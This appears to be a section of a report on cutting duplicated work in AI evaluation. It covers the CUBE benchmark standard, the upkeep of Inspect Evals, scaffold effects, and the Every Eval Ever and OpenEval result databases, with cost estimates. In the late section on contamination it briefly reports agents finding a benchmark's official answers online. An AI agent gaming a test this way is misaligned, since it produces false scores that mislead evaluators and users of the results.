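Inspect Evals saves work only for people who use Inspect. Someone with another harness has to port the same benchmarks again, and there are several alternatives, including NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, Harbor, and OpenEnv from Meta and Hugging Face. Lacoste and colleagues call this repeated work an "integration tax".

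Their proposal, Common Unified Benchmark Environments (CUBE), is a set of rules for how benchmarks and testing platforms communicate. A benchmark's author writes one wrapper that follows the rules, and the benchmark then runs on any platform that supports them. The rules cover four levels:

- Task: how an agent sees its surroundings, acts and receives a score.
- Benchmark: how a platform lists the tasks and starts anything they share, such as WebArena's websites.
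- Package: how to install the benchmark and what hardware it needs.
- Registry: a public catalogue with each benchmark's licence, size and requirements. It stores no code, so authors keep control of their work.

Each benchmark must also include a few trial tasks and a scripted agent that solves them. If the script doesn't get full marks, the installation or the grader is faulty, and the user learns this without paying to run a model. The trial can't detect a grader that accepts wrong solutions.

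Without a standard, connecting b benchmarks to p platforms takes b × p wrappers, one for each pair. A standard reduces the total to b + p, because each benchmark needs only one wrapper and each platform only one connector. For 50 benchmarks and eight platforms, that is 58 pieces of code instead of 400.

The figure of 400 is too high in practice, since few platforms need every benchmark. If each benchmark runs on an average of m platforms, the total without a standard is b × m, and a standard reduces it when m is above 1 + p/b. In this example the threshold is 1.16, so a modest overlap in the benchmarks that platforms run is enough.

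Baack and colleagues' data on 2025 release announcements allow a more realistic estimate. If each of the eleven developers had its own harness and did all its own porting, they would have needed between 441 and 526 wrappers for their 231 benchmarks, one for each developer's use of a benchmark. With a shared standard, they would need 242 pieces of code, one for each benchmark and one for each harness, which is about half as many. The saving would look like 90% only if every developer were assumed to use every benchmark, which would take 2,541 wrappers.

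Lacoste and colleagues recognise that adoption is a problem, because platforms and benchmark authors each have little reason to adopt a standard until enough of the other group has. CUBE covered nine benchmarks in March 2026, when Harbor had at least 46 and AgentBeats, which proposes its own standard, had more than 250. The AI Alliance, which hosts CUBE's code, lists ten.

A second standard would add little to the total. If each of the 50 benchmarks followed one of two standards and all eight platforms supported both, the total would be 66. The bigger objection is that many benchmarks may not be worth wrapping. Lacoste and colleagues consider supporting a small, well-chosen set instead, but argue that developers would then design agents to suit those few tests. That worry is fair, but a wrapper does not fix a faulty question or update an abandoned project, like the many in Solanke's catalogue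 of safety benchmarks.

### Why code is easier to share than questions

A second version of a benchmark's code, unlike a second set of questions, is mostly a nuisance because it can produce different scores that people mistake for differences between models. Users therefore want the same code, and a common version can replace nearly all of their separate work.

A framework such as Inspect also lasts longer than any one benchmark, because it can run new benchmarks after current ones are saturated. The wrapper for a particular benchmark is useful only as long as the benchmark is, so it has less time to save as much work as it took to write.

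Sharing code also reveals few commercial secrets. Competitors learn little about Anthropic's next model from its findings on memory limits, but they can use those findings to get more reliable scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method when they reset the time and memory limits for version 4.0, so everyone who runs that version benefits.

Repairs can be shared in the same way. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks, although its makers had reviewed it extensively before release. About 12 of these tasks had problems because outside software or websites had changed since the release. The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than ten points, and users of the new version don't have to repeat that work.

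A mistake in shared code reaches everyone who uses it, as with any central source. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect records a fix for a bug that made Claude models fail if Inspect did not recognise them and the agent's tools changed during a test. The bug could have made a new model look worse than it was to every tester at once. Users of Inspect Evals reported both visible crashes and silent errors, the more dangerous of the two. But private versions of the code would have faults too, as would private versions of the questions.

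### Developers prefer their own scaffolds

A developer that has tuned its model to its own scaffold has good reason to reject a shared one. After the CORE-Bench result, the leaderboard's organisers concluded that they could no longer assume one scaffold suits every model.

Other evidence suggests that the advantage is often small. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's general scaffolds, using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found that neither product did better. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% with Claude Code and 80.5% with the benchmark's own scaffold, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Each score has a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Buchanan and colleagues found that a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 disappeared when they allowed more time,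 so the better scaffold's advantage had mostly been speed.

The best arrangement is probably to share the containers and graders and let each developer use its own scaffold. Inspect already allows this. It would save less work than sharing everything, but developers build scaffolds for their products anyway. Independent testers could run each model twice, once with the developer's scaffold and once with a common one, and publish both scores.

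### Too large for one package

Maintenance has been a bigger problem for Inspect Evals than rivalry. In 2025 its maintainers asked the UK institute to fund three full-time posts and received funding for 1.2. That left them with at most two-thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer most bug reports and contributions on schedule. They appealed for $50,000 to cover the gap, and individual grant-makers provided it.

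Three full-time posts would have cost about £90,000 for three months, or £360,000 a year. Leaving aside the volunteers' time, the library is worth that if it saves its users more than three engineers' full-time work in total. Ten organisations each saving four months of work a year would be enough. That seems plausible given the list of users, but nobody has measured it, and every check that users repeat reduces the saving.

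Besides the difficulty with money, the benchmarks were hard to keep compatible. They shared one software package, so they needed compatible versions of the same outside programs, and updating a program for one benchmark could break another. Thorough reviews also slowed contributions. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable". The library has accepted no new benchmark code since 8 May 2026. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to a fixed version.

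Automated checks confirm that the repository and version exist, and Claude checks that the code looks runnable, matches its description and does nothing malicious. The guidelines on validity and scoring used to be compulsory but are now optional. The register makes benchmarks easier to find and spreads the upkeep among their authors, but users have lost the most valuable part of the service, the assurance that somebody central has checked each new port.

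The volunteers' role has also shrunk. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the library and accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, according to the page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Others can report faults and upload logs.

Some benchmarks are also still ported more than once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* catalogue lists SWE-bench Verified and the data-science benchmark DS-1000 twice each, once from Inspect Evals and once from Harbor. Different versions of a benchmark can give different results. On one task from RExBench, a test of research skills, an agent succeeded in all three runs of the Harbor version but in two of three runs of the original. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, and finding out would mean paying for more.

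Having code that runs also doesn't guarantee that anyone can reconstruct an old score. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) examined 124 evaluations in a fixed version of Inspect Evals and found enough evidence to reconstruct a published claim for only 14. The others often lacked the models' original answers or the grader's decisions. Running the test again costs more money and produces a new result, which cannot show whether the old one was right. Abbas and colleagues had already complained that organisations waste computing power by reproducing each other's results, and proposed a shared database of trusted logs.

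## Every Eval Ever: sharing results instead of questions

The shared database of logs that Abbas and colleagues proposed would save the most money on agent benchmarks, which cost far more to run than lists of questions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. That paid for 21,730 attempts at tasks, at an average of $1.84 each, but some models cost much more. They estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on websites, would cost about $20,000, so they used a cheaper model for that benchmark.

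The $40,000 covered only one run of each combination, and agents' results vary between runs. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an agent's score on one customer-service benchmark can fall from 60% to 25% if a task counts as solved only when the agent succeeds in eight out of eight runs. Running every combination eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill to roughly $320,000. The leaderboard's team has paused adding new models, according to the project's website, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

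Hugging Face argues that much of this spending is repeated. A frontier developer pays for a set of runs, then academics, auditors and journalists pay for overlapping ones, and most of them publish a single percentage that nobody else can build on. The article doesn't count how often this happens. Repeated runs can also be useful. If eight groups each run a test once and publish the result of every task, they can combine their results to see which tasks the agent solves every time.

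### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Researchers can estimate a model's score from a small fraction of an ordinary question list. One method reduces MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks can't be cut by nearly as much. The short version of SWE-bench Verified on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has only 50 tasks, each involving a long series of actions. A handful of tasks that ranks agents correctly with one scaffold also may not do so with another.

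Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a more modest shortcut that depends on earlier results, which is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. A task that 95% of agents solve therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one that half of them solve.

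The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks. For the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, it kept 21 tasks and saved a median of $94.50 on a run that normally costs about $163. When Ndzomga tried it on scaffolds absent from the earlier results, agents still ranked similarly on the short and full tests, with an average correlation of 0.93. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable, so the short test is good for choosing between agents but not for measuring how capable one is.

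The filter needs five to ten complete runs by other agents to be usable. A complete run across six of the benchmarks costs about $720, and the filter saves about $450 of that. A developer that had to pay for ten complete runs to find the right tasks would spend $7,200 and have to test 16 more agents to recover the money. If others have already published their results task by task, the developer saves money from the first agent it tests.

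Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. That is doubtful for agent benchmarks, because using a result twice halves its cost per user, and Ndzomga's filter often cuts the cost by more than half. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks where every test involves training a model from scratch, because there is no general method for shortening them.

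### What one record contains

Every Eval Ever is a common format for test results and a public database of them. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* dates the project's launch to February 2026 and explains how contributors can display their scores on a model's public page. This gives them some reason to take part.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe the format. Each record is a text file that a program can read, and it covers one model's run, with up to five kinds of information:

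- Source: who ran the test, and whether they developed the model.
- Model: its exact name and the service or software that ran it.
- Settings: for example, the maximum length of an answer and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.
- Result: the score, its uncertainty, and whether a higher or lower number is better.
- Individual answers: an optional second file with each question, response and mark.

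The record also names the harness. This matters for two published scores of LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta:

| Field | One record | Another record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA 65B |
| Benchmark | MMLU | MMLU |
| Harness | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness |
| Score | 63.7% | 48.8% |

Without the row for the harness, the two records would seem to contradict each other, and a reader might conclude that one of the testers had made a mistake. A rival model that scored 55% would beat LLaMA or lose to it depending on which figure its developer quoted. Researchers at Hugging Face needed a long investigation to trace the difference to the harnesses, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. If the records had included the harness, anyone could have seen immediately that the two tests used different ones.

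The definition of the score can cause the same confusion. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

L is the model's total prediction error on the text, and N is the text's length. Some programs measure length in words and others in *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model reads. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text. Suppose compressing the model damages it and raises its perplexity to 7 per token. The damaged copy would look better than the original if it were compared with a published figure of 8.79 that had no unit. A reader who knows the text's length in both words and tokens can convert one figure into the other, but no formula converts a HELM score into one from the LM Evaluation Harness.

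### How large the database is

Few evaluators would retype their old results into a new format, so the project provides programs that convert them. These programs handle output from HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, and volunteers have written others for public leaderboards. By May 2026 the database had results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, collected from 31 formats.

These totals overstate the variety. Batzner and colleagues' list of the most tested models counts "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" separately, and also includes "Human". IBM Research says many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers often leave out the settings. More than 98% of all results don't identify the service that ran the model.

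The database accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing. If a third person submitted a LLaMA score without naming the harness, the checking software would issue a warning but accept the record, and later users could exclude it. A stricter rule would have kept the data cleaner but left out most existing results, so the lenient rule seems right for a new project.

### Research without new runs

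Batzner and colleagues give examples of what people can learn from stored results. On CocoaBench, a test of digital assistants, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but the stored costs were $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw. A company with similar work can choose Codex and save a third of its running costs without paying for its own test.

They also estimated the difficulty of individual questions in three benchmarks, using about 36,000 stored answers from between 46 and 69 models per benchmark, without collecting any new ones. The science questions in GPQA Diamond were more similar in difficulty than the word puzzles in Wordle Arena, which suggests that GPQA could go quickly from hard to saturated. Akhtar and colleagues' study of saturation also used data from Every Eval Ever.

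Old results are worth reusing only if they are right. To check some, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM's official records. Most scores matched closely, but a few old records had serious problems:

- On a benchmark about matching product descriptions, the old and new runs had no questions in common, although their question numbers matched perfectly. An update to a software library had changed the order of the rows, so the same instructions selected different questions.
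- On a reasoning benchmark, the model Pythia had officially scored zero. Its answers began with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer, so it marked blank responses.

Anyone who reused Pythia's score of zero would have repeated the mistake, and nobody could have found the cause from the score alone. Kapoor and colleagues also needed full logs to discover that a scaffold supplied with one benchmark contained some of that benchmark's test questions. They had to discard runs they had already paid for.

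### Cost to reproduce is not money saved

Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing every result in the database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They assume 230,000 results, each from a benchmark with 1,000 short questions:

| Assumption | Cost per result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Very cheap model, no AI grader | $0.018 | About $4,100 |
| Mid-priced model with an AI grader | $0.96 | About $221,000 |
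| Expensive model with an AI grader | $1.60 | About $368,000 |

They consider the lowest figure unrealistic and call the whole estimate conservative because it leaves out agent tests, repeated runs and failed attempts. Leaving out agent tests makes a large difference. Ndzomga counts 242 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard that cost about $46,000 in total, or $190 each. That total is about an eighth of the highest estimate for all 230,000 results.

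A stored result saves money only when somebody would otherwise have run the same test. Nobody would have rerun all 230,000 tests, so none of these figures measures the money saved.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 100,000 results, mostly from Every Eval Ever, and found that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party. Even at $1.60 a run, repeating each of the remaining roughly 900 pairs once would have cost only about $1,400. If the duplication Hugging Face describes is as large as its article suggests, it must therefore be mostly in agent tests or unpublished runs.

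Some of the repeated tests were also useful. In 181 cases, several organisations reported the same measurement for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' threshold of 5%. Chance explains some of this, since the threshold does not account for sampling error. But a user who relied on a single report would not have known that another organisation got a different result.

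### Keeping every answer

OpenEval, a separate repository, focuses on individual answers, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items, or about 67 per item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a paper by OpenEval's makers, argues that research groups duplicate effort because each must find and clean this kind of data itself.

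Finding old answers, matching the names of models and converting formats probably costs more in labour than generating the answers again would cost in computing. At Batzner and colleagues' highest price, regenerating 10.7 million short answers would cost about $17,000, which is less than many researchers earn in three months. The labour could easily take longer than that.

Stored answers can also reduce the work of checking questions. If the models that do best on the rest of a test get a question wrong more often than weaker models do, its reference answer may be wrong or its wording ambiguous. OpenEval reports several such questions in MMLU. A reviewer could start with those instead of reading the whole test, much as OpenAI used software to choose which SWE-bench Pro problems its engineers should review.

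The same data can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. The old benchmark bAbI includes deduction puzzles such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" OpenEval grouped 1,000 of these puzzles by which models solved them. The groups largely followed the animal in the answer. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models apparently preferred certain animals, so their scores partly reflected that preference rather than reasoning ability.

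### Reports that fill themselves in

A standard format saves less work if people have to fill it in by hand. Developers already publish model cards, and researchers keep proposing checklists for datasets, benchmarks and audits. Reuel and colleagues warn that each new form can duplicate effort because evaluators have to re-enter much of the same information. They add that such documentation has had little uptake in the past.

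Their Evaluation Cards therefore draw mostly on existing sources. Software combines test results from Every Eval Ever with public catalogues of models and automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks. It also treats "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model. The cards show researchers which settings are missing, and show policymakers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

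Automation can't supply information that nobody published. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the information that the cards ask for. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the maximum answer length. Recording these settings when a test runs takes almost no effort, since the harness already has them, but recovering them a year later may be impossible.

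### Closer to electricity data

Past results are much more like electricity data than test questions are. They stay the same no matter how many rivals read them, and they are scattered across many sources, so one group can clean them for everyone. Every Eval Ever also keeps both LLaMA scores, as Open Power System Data kept the competing figures for French power stations. Contributors correct a record by adding a new one that points to the original, which can't be overwritten, so older studies remain traceable.

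The resemblance is weaker when users want to know how a model behaves now. Companies can change a model without changing its name, and Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers did so without notice. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran two benchmarks of mental-health advice and got different results on one of them, probably because the current versions of the models behave differently. An old score may therefore describe a model that customers can no longer use, though the stored record may then be the only evidence of how that model behaved.

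### What the database can't replace

European power companies must by law publish their data, but AI developers choose which results to release and tend to highlight the flattering ones. They also disclose less than outside evaluators about how they ran the tests. Reuel and colleagues had reports from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. A rival that wants a fair comparison with its own model would have to guess the settings or run the test itself.

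Publishing individual answers also risks contamination, because the logs usually include the questions and often the reference answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents located a benchmark's official answers online. OpenEval's makers suggest keeping some items private, checking who gets access or delaying publication. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, so a one-year delay would have left other users only six months to benefit from the published answers.

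A benchmark's owner could instead publish only which numbered tasks each agent solved. Ndzomga's filter needs only this data, so other testers could still shorten the benchmark without seeing its questions in the results. But they couldn't use the data to find faulty questions or leaked answers.

The largest limit for frontier developers is that a new model has no past results. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of its model during training and compares the final one with four rivals. If each full set of agent tests costs about $800, the median in Ndzomga's study, testing its own versions costs $80,000 and testing the rivals costs $3,200. Even if the database has complete results for all four rivals, the developer saves less than 4% of the total. The filter could save more by shortening the other tests, but Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability can make the selected tasks too easy,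 and frontier developers are trying to produce such jumps.

The database could be much more useful to a customer choosing among five released models. Testing them would cost $4,000 at the same price, and the customer could avoid nearly all of that cost if the database had trustworthy results for all five.
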